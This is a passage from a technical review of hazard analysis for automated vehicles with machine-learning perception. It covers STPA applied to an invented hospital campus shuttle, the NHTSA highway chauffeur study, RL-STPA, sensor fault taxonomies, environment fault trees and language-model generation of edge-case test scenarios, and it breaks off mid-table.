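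The Mars Polar Lander shows how a wrong process model can destroy a machine even when no component has failed. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down on landing. Sensitive sensors on the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this behaviour, but the software requirements did not cover it. The false signal therefore set the process model to "on the ground" while the lander was still about 40 metres up, and the software shut down the engines, as it should have done after a real touchdown.

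A learning component can produce the same kind of error. If the shuttle's detector omits a pedestrian, the planner's process model shows an empty road, which is essentially Molloy and McDermid's "hazardous internal system state". In STPA, analysts look for mismatches between the process model and the world, whatever the cause, so they do not have to decide whether the omission counts as a fault.

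### The steps, applied to the campus shuttle

#### Losses, hazards and constraints

The team begins by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. These usually include deaths and injuries but can also include a failed mission or a leak of private data. For the shuttle, the team might choose two:

- L1: Death or injury of anyone inside or outside the shuttle
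- L2: A patient reaches emergency care too late

The next list contains hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. This definition is narrower than "potential source of harm" because a hazard must be something the designers can control. In their nuclear plant example, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not.

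They also warn against naming components at this stage. "Brake failure" is a cause, and a team that lists it as a hazard may overlook other reasons why a vehicle does not stop. They recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and advise against the word "unsafe" because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means. The shuttle's hazards could be:

- H1: The shuttle moves within 1 m of a pedestrian (L1)
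- H2: The shuttle slows more sharply than standing passengers or following traffic can cope with (L1)
- H3: The shuttle obstructs an emergency route (L1, L2)

Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shuttle must stay at least 1 m from pedestrians while it is moving". A second kind of constraint specifies what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Neither should prescribe a technical solution, because it is too early to rule out alternatives.

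#### The control structure

The team then draws the system as a set of control loops, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. In the shuttle's main loop, the planner commands the brakes, the brakes slow the shuttle, and the camera and detector send back a list of pedestrians. The dispatcher is above the planner and can stop the service, and receives light and rain readings. The hospital's managers are above the dispatcher. If they complain about queues, the dispatcher may be more willing to keep the shuttle running in heavy rain.

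An analyst could draw the detector as part of the feedback or the controller. The choice probably matters little, provided somebody examines what happens when the detector's output is wrong.

#### Unsafe control actions

For each control action, the team asks when it would be hazardous to omit it, to provide it, to provide it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each answer must name the context that makes the action unsafe. For the planner's "brake" command, the results could include:

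| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Planner does not brake when a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path | H1 |
| Provided wrongly | Planner brakes hard on a clear road when a cyclist is close behind | H2 |
| Too late | Planner brakes from 25 km/h when a pedestrian in the path is already less than 11.5 m away | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | Planner releases the brakes while a pedestrian is still in the path | H1 |
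| Applied too long | Planner keeps the brakes on in front of the ambulance entrance while an ambulance is waiting | H3 |

The last row describes the shuttle's intended behaviour. STPA compares actions with hazards rather than with the design, so a team can identify this behaviour as unsafe, but only if its list of hazards includes the blocked emergency route. The analysis depends on that list much as HAZOP depends on a correct statement of intent, but a list of losses is shorter, and hospital staff can check it without knowing anything about software.

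#### Loss scenarios

In the final step, the team explains how each unsafe action could come about. The row "stopped too soon" could lead to this scenario:

1. A visitor on crutches crosses the road, and the shuttle correctly stops 2 m away.
2. The visitor drops a crutch and crouches to pick it up.
3. The detector has seen few crouching people in training and stops reporting the visitor.
4. The list of pedestrians is now empty, so the planner's process model shows a clear path.
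5. The planner releases the brakes, because its rule is to wait until the path is clear.
6. If the shuttle accelerates at 1 m/s², it reaches the visitor two seconds later at about 7 km/h.

Every part of the shuttle has worked as built. The detector's performance is limited, but the planner's rule also contributes, because it treats a person missing from the list as having left the road. (Uber's software had a similar flaw, in that it discarded an object's history after each change of class.) Engineers can correct the rule even if they cannot make the detector recognise everyone who crouches.

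The team might therefore write the constraint "after stopping for a pedestrian, the shuttle must not move until there is evidence that the pedestrian has left its path". An empty list would not count as evidence. Engineers could meet this constraint by remembering the person's last position, adding a short-range sensor or asking the dispatcher to check a video image.

Under the new constraint, the shuttle could wait indefinitely, possibly in front of the ambulance entrance, if the detector briefly mistakes a reflection for a person. The team would then need a second constraint, such as alerting the dispatcher after a certain waiting time. Because both constraints refer to the same list of hazards, the conflict between them is easier to notice than in separate rows of a HAZOP worksheet.

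Leveson and Thomas also include scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but the system does not carry it out properly. For example, the planner might command braking in time on a slope covered with wet leaves, but the shuttle still slides into someone.

Writing scenarios is the least structured part of the method. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal approach, intended to help new practitioners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. Thomas (2024) says it has been tested for eight years. The process model shows analysts where a misreading would matter, but even with the more formal approach they need other sources to work out what could cause one, for example that crouching might confuse their detector.

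### The highway chauffeur study

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applies STPA in detail to accidents without failures. It analyses a generic "highway chauffeur" for divided highways, much like the one in the PEGASUS project. The system has Level 3 automation, so the driver need not watch the road but must take over when asked. The study covers how the car uses cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps to stay centred in its lane and to change lanes. The researchers worked on paper, without simulation or road tests.

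#### Joining the two standards

Becker and colleagues wanted to show how a company could combine the concept phase of ISO 26262 with the preliminary 2019 version of ISO 21448. That version officially covered only driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, so they were also extending it to a higher level of automation. Their combined process has common steps, with some differences in what each standard needs:

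| Step | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 (2019 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system | Functions, boundaries and interactions | Also the types of sensor, the main algorithms and their known limits |
| Find vehicle-level hazards | HAZOP and STPA | The same analysis |
| Assess the risk | Assign an ASIL | Check whether harm is possible and hard to avoid; no ASIL |
| Set safety goals | Required | Optional |
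| Look for causes | FMEA and STPA, for failures | Known limits and STPA, for triggering events |
| Respond | Functional safety concept | Changes to the function |

A single STPA can serve both standards. The team assigns scenarios with electronic failures to ISO 26262, and those with misuse or performance limits to ISO 21448. Becker and colleagues carried out only the ISO 21448 part in this study, but an earlier project had applied the ISO 26262 part to a lane-centring system. Two of the four hazards they found were also in that project, which supports using a shared list of hazards. The earlier project had one further hazard, unexpected loss of lane centring, which Becker and colleagues left out because only an electronic failure would cause it.

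The extra detail in the first row matters for planning. ISO 26262 does not require a team to name its sensor technology in the item definition, but the team cannot list a sensor's limits until it has chosen the technology. Choosing specific cameras or radars later may introduce new limits, so the team may have to repeat part of the analysis.

#### From control actions to hazards

Becker and colleagues based the losses in their analysis on the crash types recorded in a US database of fatal accidents. They defined three control actions for the highway chauffeur: adjust the car's position in its lane, change lanes at constant speed, and ask the driver to take over. For each action, they listed the circumstances that could affect its safety and examined every combination.

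The analysis of the takeover request combined three driver states (attentive, inattentive or unknown) with three positions of the car relative to its ODD (well within it, approaching the limit or at the limit), giving nine contexts. It used six guide words instead of the usual four, so this one action produced 54 combinations. A logic-reduction algorithm then merged combinations that led to the same result.

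The analysis led to four vehicle-level hazards and five possible safety goals:

| Hazard | Safety goal |
|---|---|
| Car leaves its lane or the road while the system is active | Prevent lane departures during lane centring |
| Car changes lanes into an occupied or obstructed space | Make sure the target lane is clear beside the car and for a set distance ahead and behind |
| Car does not complete a lane change and stays between lanes | Return the car safely to its original lane |
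| System interferes with a more important safety system | Give priority to the system that matters most for safety |

The fifth goal, which applies to the first three hazards, is to alert the driver early enough before the system switches off or leaves its ODD. Becker and colleagues did not specify the distances and warning times, which is reasonable for a generic system. The goal of returning to the original lane needs more thought, because another car may have moved into the gap.

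Becker and colleagues included safety goals in their ISO 21448 analysis so that engineers could trace each later measure back to a hazard. The industry experts they interviewed disagreed about whether safety goals belong in such an analysis.

#### From unsafe actions to triggering events

The next task was to find triggering events, the 2019 version's term for what the 2022 standard calls triggering conditions. Becker and colleagues first listed the known limits of each sensor and algorithm. They then used STPA to look for more, asking how each component, each connection and the surroundings could contribute to an unsafe control action. Three of their examples show the links:

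| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System steers away from the centre of the lane | Car leaves its lane | Software takes skid marks or old markings for lane lines; an obstruction blocks the camera's view |
| System starts a lane change behind another vehicle but moves over too late | Car stays between lanes | Software is slow to update the free space in the next lane; a film of water weakens the radar signal |
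| Driver presses the brake harder during an automated lane change | Car stays between lanes or moves into an occupied space | Driver does not understand the system or brakes by reflex |

To find relevant surroundings, they compiled 210 variables from the crash database, the 2019 version of the standard and an existing description of operating conditions. The list helped them find some less obvious cases. For example, the system may follow the car ahead where lane markings are missing, and the database's entry for swerving vehicles led them to consider what would happen if that car were swerving.

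They listed 59 triggering events for the technology: 10 for the camera, 6 for the radar, 4 for positioning and maps, 35 for the nine algorithms and 4 for the system as a whole. Another 22 concerned the driver and the controls.

It is hard to tell how much STPA contributed to these numbers, because the tables do not separate its results from limits the analysts already knew. In *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, an earlier conference paper from the same project, Rau, Becker and Brewer used STPA only for driver misuse and analysed the sensors and algorithms directly. The 2020 study therefore shows that STPA can organise such an analysis, but gives little evidence of what a team would miss without it.

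Many of the 59 entries also describe an error without a circumstance that would cause it. One entry is that the software may miscalculate the free space in the target lane. Under the 2022 standard, this is a wrong output whose triggering condition is still unknown. A triggering condition such as "a film of water on the radar antenna" is much more useful to a test engineer.

Rau and colleagues show how to make a vague entry more specific. They start with software that places the lane lines wrongly, then add heavy traffic and a shoulder that is open as a driving lane but narrows without adequate warning signs. In this scenario, the software may misjudge the width of the lane and let the car drift into the next one.

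The traceability that the method is supposed to provide also contains mistakes. Four triggering events refer to a hazard H6, but the list of hazards ends at H4. A team that uses these links to decide which tests to run should check them with software.

### Trained policies without a process model

A machine trained by reinforcement learning, like other end-to-end designs, may have no explicit process model for an analyst to inspect. During training, the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and develops a policy for choosing actions. Any representation of its surroundings is spread across the numbers in a neural network.

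*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first step of STPA but replaces the control structure with a breakdown of the mission into phases. The team trains the policy on the whole mission but examines it one phase at a time, and looks for loss scenarios by experiment. The team then uses the results to limit where the machine may operate or to change its training, and tests it again.

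They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest and land. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. Their unsafe actions have the usual STPA form: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is nothing to avoid, reacts too late, or does not turn far enough. They then flew it past a tree in increasing wind:

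| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures in both this test and the 9 m/s test mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training, but the evidence seems too weak. The tests they plot had 20 flights each, and 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). If the 95% success rate also comes from 20 flights, one of them failed. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, which is one of the hazards they list.

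Senczyszyn and colleagues identified extra training in wind and a penalty for flying too close as remedies, but left the results to future work. They acknowledged that their tests can miss rare cases and can show correlations between conditions and failures, but not what happens inside the network.

RL-STPA's main drawback for concept-phase work is that it needs a trained policy. Before one exists, a team can still divide the mission into phases, write the table of unsafe actions and decide which conditions to test. For the shuttle, the team could plan tests of the "release the brakes" command with people who crouch, fall or bend over, even if the final design has no separate detector.

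### Control that people and machines share

STPA treats a human as another controller with a process model, so human and automated controllers can be analysed in the same way. Becker and colleagues did this for the driver of a highway chauffeur, dividing the driver's part into recognising the situation, judging what to do and acting. The driver's control actions include steering, braking and switching the system on or off.

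Each controller's process model must also include the other controller. The software may misclassify a deliberate turn of the steering wheel as an accidental touch and ignore it. It may also hand control back at the end of the warning period even if the driver is still looking at a phone. The driver may take over and then find that another safety system is operating the brakes. Analysing one controller at a time could miss these conflicts.

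Becker and colleagues first listed bad handovers as a separate hazard. They later reclassified them as triggering events because a bad handover harms someone only through another hazard, such as the car leaving its lane. This keeps the list of hazards short but makes handovers less prominent, so a team should check that they are not overlooked among dozens of other causes.

Sometimes it is not clear who controls whom. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines an early-warning system, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Its alarms are feedback if physicians may ignore them, but if the hospital requires physicians to act on every alarm, the system in effect controls the physicians. The same software therefore needs different control diagrams depending on hospital policy.

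This was one of three cases from which Rismani and colleagues developed a guide for applying STPA to AI systems, the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). The others were an insulin pump with doses chosen by reinforcement learning, and software that artists use to turn text into pictures for storyboards. The guide keeps all four steps of STPA, with several changes:

- Losses include social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity, as well as injuries and poor performance.
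- Analysts draw boundaries around the processes of collecting data, building the model and using it, because developers can control these better than what the model learns.
- Data sets, models and safety filters can appear in the control diagram, and their roles may change with the context.
- Loss scenarios include changes in a model's abilities after retraining, an update or use for a new purpose.

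The boundary around data collection is probably the most useful for a vehicle team. Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found that the people who built a model had no way to send feedback to those who had collected the data, often at a different time and for another purpose. The shuttle team could add a link to its control structure from the detector's developers to the people who photograph the campus. If nobody can name the person who would ask for pictures of crouching people, the team has found a gap in this feedback before training starts.

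Rismani and colleagues show that analysts can apply STPA to very different AI systems, but they did not test whether their changes lead to better results. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. The team also tried the guide with students on a graduate course and revised it in response. They caution that different analysts may reach different results, and that describing every relationship as control and feedback can miss how people influence each other or make decisions together.

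Designers can also limit what depends on a person's beliefs. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a trained model that helps operators respond to leaks while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. In STPA terms, its forecast becomes part of the operator's process model, and an operator who trusts a forecast that is too low may wait too long to respond. The emergency shutdown is independent of the trained model and triggers when the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration, so a wrong forecast cannot prevent it.

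### The lack of probabilities

STPA identifies ways an accident could happen but does not estimate how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail randomly. They suggest ranking results by the importance of the losses they lead to.

The argument is convincing for the Mars lander, whose missing requirement had no meaningful failure rate. It is weaker for the shuttle's detector because, although the detector's errors are not random, the hospital could estimate how often visitors crouch in front of the shuttle. Ranking scenarios by their losses also does little to set priorities when almost all of them end with an injured pedestrian.

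Becker and colleagues handle probability separately, after the STPA. For a car whose driver can take over, they suggest comparing the risk with a limit F:

F ≥ P1 × [P2 × P3 + (1 − P2) × P4]

P1 is the probability of meeting a triggering event that requires the driver to take over. P2 is the probability that the system does not recognise the problem and so gives no alert. P3 is the probability that a driver who gets no alert fails to prevent the accident, and P4 is the same probability for a driver who gets one.

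Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an event occurs once in 10,000 miles, the system misses one event in ten, and the driver fails half the time without an alert and 2% of the time with one. The expression in brackets is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068, and about three-quarters of it comes from events the system does not recognise. In this example, improving the alert would help much less than making the system better at recognising its own errors.

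Becker and colleagues note that data for these four are not readily available and that the formula assumes the probabilities are independent. That assumption is doubtful for misreadings, because fog that hides the lane markings from the camera may hide them from the driver too.

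## Finding the conditions that trigger misinterpretation

A team can use FMEA, HAZOP or STPA to arrive at the entry "detector misses a pedestrian". For a learning component, the harder step is finding the circumstances in which the miss will happen. A test engineer who receives only the entry does not know whether to test at noon or at sunset, or whether the pedestrian should be a walker or a porter with a bed.

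Failure-based analysis seldom needs to identify triggering conditions, because a broken cable is broken in any weather. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, points out that two techniques illustrated in ISO 21448 do not identify them. One is a tree of causes, which might trace sudden braking back to a misclassified object and then to a large branch hanging low over the road. The other is a worksheet similar to an FMEA. Both record how a triggering condition relates to a hazard, but somebody must already have thought of the condition.

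Accident records are of limited help because they show which conditions cause human drivers to fail. Kramer and colleagues give the example of a metal crash barrier, whose reflections can make a radar detect an object that isn't there, a problem no human driver has. Records from automated prototypes are more relevant. Zhu, for example, reconstructed scenarios from test drives in Hamburg in which the safety driver had to take over. But there may be no prototype at the concept phase, so the team has to search for triggering conditions mostly by reasoning.

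Sensor physics is a sensible starting point because analysing it requires only the architecture sketch and the ODD. The team can then look at gaps in the training data, unusual objects and behaviour, interactions with other functions, and misuse. Combinations of these conditions come last because they draw on everything found before.

### Sensor physics: a checklist from a taxonomy

Engineers already know a great deal about what degrades a sensor's output. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed this knowledge for cameras, lidar and radar and sorted it by root cause into five categories:

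- Hardware: worn, damaged or malfunctioning parts, such as dead pixels or a fading laser
- Environmental: outside influences on the signal or the sensor, such as fog or mud
- Calibration: wrong or drifting settings, such as a camera knocked out of alignment
- Software: errors in the sensor's own built-in software, such as lost data
- Synergistic: several causes acting together, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture

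For each entry, they list the mechanism, the visible symptom, the type of sensor and the part of the sensor affected. The environmental entries are the most useful for finding triggering conditions:

| Sensor | Environmental influences | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare, low sun, raindrops, condensation, fog | Lost contrast; parts of the scene hidden |
| Lidar | Fog, rain, snow, dirt or ice on the window, light-absorbing surfaces, other lidars | Shorter range; missing or false points |
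| Radar | Water or dirt on the cover, highly reflective surroundings | Weaker signal; "ghost" objects |

Possenti and colleagues assign environmental effects to ISO 21448, and hardware, calibration and software problems mainly to ISO 26262. Synergistic entries fall between the two standards. Possenti and colleagues call all of these "faults", while acknowledging that outside conditions are not sensor faults in the strict ISO sense. In this reference, water on an intact lens is a triggering condition and a crack in the lens is a fault.

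The resulting images can look much the same, so the symptom alone is not enough to classify an entry. A blurred picture may come from condensation or from a defective stabiliser, and only the stabiliser needs repair. The boundary is also uncertain in some cases, such as a calibration that drifts with age, which may belong under either standard depending on the analysis.

To build a checklist for the invented campus shuttle, the team would take the camera entries and ask where and when each could arise on the campus:

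| Entry | Where and when on the campus | Where to analyse it |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | West-facing road to the main entrance, late afternoon | Triggering conditions |
| Drops on the lens | During light rain and for a while afterwards; spray from passing ambulances | Triggering conditions |
| Condensation | Beside the laundry's steam vent on cold mornings | Triggering conditions |
| Fog | Low ground near the car park, autumn mornings | Triggering conditions |
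| Dead pixels | Anywhere | FMEA |
| Cracked lens that lets in moisture | Wet days after a stone has hit the lens | Both |

People who know the hospital need to fill in the middle column, because no general taxonomy can supply its entries. Doing so can also reveal gaps in the ODD. For example, fog is outside the shuttle's ODD, but on a foggy morning the dispatcher's light and rain readings could both be acceptable, so the shuttle would keep running.

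Analysts can sometimes use a simple formula to gauge how much a condition matters. Possenti and colleagues use one to set fog levels for lidar. If V is the visibility in metres, the fog's extinction coefficient is σ = 3.912 / V, and the fog multiplies the strength of a laser return from distance r by exp(−2σr). With a visibility of 100 m, σ is about 0.039, so a return from 30 m away keeps about 10% of its strength. They use the formula to grade the severity of fog, not to model how far a lidar can detect things.

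They also published software with 94 routines for adding such effects to recorded sensor data, 41 of them for cameras. A team could apply the camera routines to photographs of the campus and run an existing pedestrian detector on the results. But the severity levels, from "mild" to "extreme", are not calibrated against real degraded sensors, and the shuttle's own detector may have different weaknesses. The test would suggest which effects deserve attention, but not how often the shuttle will fail to detect a pedestrian.

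The taxonomy is deliberately limited to the stages before the trained model, so it covers poor images but not good images that the model misreads. For example, a checklist made from it would not include a patient on a bed in perfect light.

### Gaps in the training data

The team can find such cases by comparing the pictures it has, or plans to collect, with the people and conditions in the ODD. For the shuttle, five kinds of people and four combinations of light and weather make a grid of 20 cells. Its pictures come mostly from city streets in daylight, so one or two cells will hold nearly all of them and the cells for beds will be empty.

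An empty cell is a candidate triggering condition. The detector might still work there, for example by recognising the porter and reporting a person in roughly the right place. A full cell doesn't guarantee correct detection, because 500 pictures of wheelchair users may all show them from the front. Like any data requirement, the grid also omits conditions nobody thought of. Zhu lists a concrete barrier the same colour as the road and an election poster at a crosswalk, which few people would include when planning an image collection.

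### Unusual objects and behaviour

Zhu divides difficult environmental conditions into three types: the presence or absence of something, such as a faded lane marking; a behaviour, such as a tractor losing hay; and an interaction, such as a school bus blocking the road. A team that records a condition separately from the full scenario can reuse it, for example by testing "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" on a straight road and again at a junction.

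Zhu's method for finding these conditions, scenario-based hazard and fault analysis, has three steps:

1. Divide a driving scenario into phases according to what the vehicle intends to do, and list everything relevant in each phase, from road markings to the weather.
2. Apply guide words to the intended manoeuvres to find what the vehicle might do instead, and keep the hazardous results.
3. For each hazardous manoeuvre, draw a grid with the listed objects as rows and the stages of processing as columns, from obtaining information to acting. In each cell, ask whether the object could disturb that stage and lead to the manoeuvre.

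The third step adds possible reasons for a misinterpretation, which an ordinary guide-word table lacks. In Zhu's worked example, a car passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, and the hazardous manoeuvre is an unnecessary stop. The row for the cyclist gives several possible reasons. The cyclist's clothes might have little contrast with the ground, the software might fail to separate the cyclist from a nearby barrier, or the planner might interpret a hand gesture as a sign that the cyclist is about to return to the middle of the lane. Experts may imagine changes to the scene, such as different clothes, as long as the car's intended manoeuvre stays the same.

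For the shuttle, the row "porter with a bed" could contain white sheets against a white wall and a patient with no upright outline. It could also contain a porter who pauses to let the shuttle pass and then sets off again, which would be difficult even for a perfect detector.

Sixteen developers and test engineers tried the method in four workshops. They analysed ten scenarios from 192 minutes of ordinary driving in Hamburg and identified 122 conditions, such as a truck with an open rear and an oncoming vehicle overtaking in the car's lane. Zhu grouped the conditions into eight clusters, including occlusion, ambiguous road markings and the behaviour of road users. Most of the conditions concerned sensing. This might be because most of the difficulties are there, or because of the order in which the experts worked through the columns.

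It is less clear that the full procedure is worth the effort. In the last workshop, the agenda allowed 100 minutes for analysing a scenario, and the experts found 20 conditions. It then allowed 20 minutes for filling in the grid without a scenario, and they found 43. The comparison is rough because the sessions did not keep to the schedule and the experts had already had practice by the time they used the grid alone. The counts also do not show how many of the conditions would make a vehicle behave dangerously. Still, a team with little time might start with the grid and analyse scenarios afterwards, as one participant suggested.

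The method's main advantage at the concept phase is that it doesn't require detailed knowledge of the system. Zhu contrasts this with the approach of Kramer and colleagues, which starts from a functional architecture, but did not run the two methods side by side. Some of the experts also found it hard to work with a generic list of functions and wanted more information about the actual system.

Environmental survey hazard analysis, a method for mobile robots, starts with what the robot may encounter and considers its functions later. For the shuttle, analysts could walk the loop with a porter at several times of day and write down everything they see. They might find a dog on a long lead, a fire hose across the road or someone sitting on the kerb to smoke. They would then ask how each encounter could lead to harm. The dog's owner may be standing safely on one side of the road while the lead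 stretches across the shuttle's path, so correctly detecting the owner would not prevent the accident. An analysis of the function "brakes for pedestrians" could easily overlook this. The survey can also miss conditions, since a team that walks the loop only in June will not see anyone in a thick winter coat.

### Other functions and misuse

Equipment elsewhere on the vehicle can create a triggering condition. If the shuttle's camera sits behind the windscreen, cabin lights that come on at dusk may cause a reflection of the passengers to appear over the road ahead. A wiper may hide a pedestrian in one image out of several, which matters if the planner waits for consecutive matching detections. The team can find such cases by checking everything on the vehicle that emits light or radio waves, moves in front of a sensor or changes a sensor's settings.

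The triggering conditions may change when the design changes. Zhu gives the example of stickers on traffic signs, which do not affect a vehicle that gets its sign information from a map. If a later version reads the signs with a camera, the stickers become a possible triggering condition.

Misuse needs a separate search, partly because Zhu's definition of a difficult environmental condition excludes it. The shuttle's description includes a dispatcher who keeps the service running in heavy rain, which would expose the detector to images outside its specified conditions. It also includes pedestrians who step out to make the shuttle stop. They may raise their arms and be so close to the camera that their feet and head are outside the picture. A collection of ordinary street photographs probably contains few people in that position.

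### Combinations: the environment fault tree

Many of these conditions are harmless alone, so the team has to work out which combinations are dangerous. Engineers have long used fault trees for this. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes must be present, while under an OR gate any one is enough. Classical fault trees assume that the causes are faults inside the system. Kramer and colleagues extended them to include the system's surroundings and called the result an environment fault tree.

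The analysts start with a vehicle-level hazard in a particular scenario. They add a branch for each internal signal whose error could lead to the hazard, then look for the cause of each error. The cause may be a random hardware fault, a design fault, a specification fault, or a wrong input from an earlier component. (Kramer and colleagues use "fault" here for some of what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies.) If the input is wrong, the analysts go back to the component that produced it, and continue until they reach the sensors. They then use each sensor's known characteristics to identify conditions that could cause errors in its output.

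The environmental conditions enter the tree through inhibit gates, which pass an error upwards only while a stated condition holds. For example, a camera that loses contrast near a bright light always has this weakness, but the gate passes the resulting error upwards only when the camera faces a low sun.

The analysts then reduce the tree to the environmental conditions and the AND and OR gates that connect them. They check whether several conditions have a common cause, and rewrite vague ones more precisely. For instance, "poor visibility" might become "fog OR heavy rain", which adds a gate. The reduced tree gives the minimal combinations of conditions sufficient to cause the hazard. Kramer and colleagues assign probabilities to these combinations when they rate the risk.

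A tree does not show the order of events, which can determine whether an accident happens. In the last step, the analysts therefore assign each condition to one or more scenes: the starting scene, the scenes before it, and the scenes that could follow. If they draw the sequence in a formal notation, engineers can derive tests from it.

#### Fog, a tunnel and a car from the left

Kramer and colleagues found one such scenario for the Highway-Chauffeur, their conceptual motorway system:

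1. The vehicle is driving in fog, which weakens its lidar.
2. It enters a tunnel, where poor lighting affects its cameras.
3. A much slower car moves into its path from the left, outside the field of view of the front radar.

Each type of sensor has a different problem. In fog outside the tunnel, the cameras and radar might still detect the slower car, and in the tunnel without fog, the lidar might. The danger arises when all three conditions hold at once, which corresponds to an AND gate. The order seems to matter too, because if the slower car had moved over well before the tunnel, the vehicle would probably have been following it already.

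The scenario is a prediction, since there was no real Highway-Chauffeur to test, but it shows why adding sensors offers limited protection. Possenti and colleagues point out that software that combines sensor data is often built on the assumption that the sensors' problems are independent. This is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar still works, but less so when several conditions coincide or when one sensor's data arrives late.

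#### A small tree for the shuttle

For the invented shuttle, the top event could be "the detector has not reported a pedestrian in the path by the time the shuttle is 11.5 m away". Three branches meet at an OR gate:

- Low sun: the camera loses contrast near a bright light. The error passes upwards if the sun is low AND the sky is clear AND the shuttle is driving towards the sun.
- A person carrying a large object: the training pictures show few people with a hidden outline. The error passes upwards if someone is carrying a large object AND it covers most of their body from the camera's side.
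- Dusk with rain: the detector copes with a dark image or a blurred one, but not with both. The error passes upwards if the light is close to 50 lux AND there are drops on the lens.

Removing the weaknesses leaves this expression:

(low sun AND clear sky AND driving towards the sun) OR (large object AND body mostly covered) OR (light near 50 lux AND drops on the lens)

Each branch can cause the top event without the others, because the shuttle has one camera and no other sensor to compensate. All the conditions are within the ODD, so the dispatcher would have no reason to stop the service. In the second branch, the object might be clearly visible in the image, but the detector reports only pedestrians to the planner, and a large cardboard box does not look like one.

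The order in which conditions occur also matters. Drops can stay on the lens after a shower, so the third branch can occur when the rain reading is already zero. The first branch may be at its worst when the shuttle turns out of a building's shadow into the sun while the camera's exposure is still set for shade. If the picture is white for half a second, the shuttle travels about 3.5 m without useful information.

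The branches can also have a common cause. If visiting hours end at sunset, visitors may be carrying bags and boxes to the car park when the sun is lowest. Rain, on the other hand, makes a clear sky less likely.

The tree is only as reliable as its list of weaknesses, which are guesses before a detector exists. The third branch in particular assumes that darkness and blur interact in a specific way that nobody has observed. It is still worth recording because it gives the team a definite combination to photograph and test later.

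### Generating conditions with language models and simulation

People run out of ideas and time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, combined two language models with a simulator on a single laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a circular room that had already learned to visit numbered tiles in the right order while avoiding obstacles.

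The first language model receives descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements, and writes layouts of obstacles and tiles. The second criticises each layout, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the robot through the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times in total, or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompts for different ones.

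Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators, one using 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. They ran each layout 50 times, for a total of 25,600 runs per method. The language models' layouts led to more unsuccessful runs and more collisions. They also pointed to a specific weakness in handling dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point. One such layout caused 144 collisions in its 50 runs.

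However, the comparison probably overstates the language models' advantage. They usually placed the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit despite their instructions. The random layouts contained fewer obstacles on average, so some of the extra collisions may have come from fuller rooms. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer test. The language models also covered a narrower range of layouts and tended to produce patterns such as circles and blocking lines. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a supplement to random generation, and acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage.

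This loop needs a trained robot, because the program uses the robot's failures to choose what to try next. Before a trained model exists, a team can use only the part in which one language model proposes scenarios and another criticises them. This may produce useful suggestions, but the team cannot check which of them would cause a misreading. The suggestions also depend on a good description of the operating conditions. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room from the instructions, the language model produced obstacles larger than the permitted size.

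Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, by Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, suggests using machine learning to combine hazardous events with HAZOP guide words and build a database of scenarios. It also suggests starting from a scenario known to be hazardous and varying its parameters in simulation. The paper presents both as concepts and reports no results.

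A team can use simulation to study geometry and timing before it has a trained detector. With a map of the campus and the sun's position through the year, the team could find every stretch of road on which the shuttle faces a low sun, and for how many minutes a day. It could also find the places where a parked ambulance hides people until they are less than 11.5 m from the shuttle. Neither result depends on how the detector works. Simulation with a substitute detector can provide only weak evidence of whether the real detector would recognise someone in low sun.

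### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Khatun and colleagues number the four areas as the standard does:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
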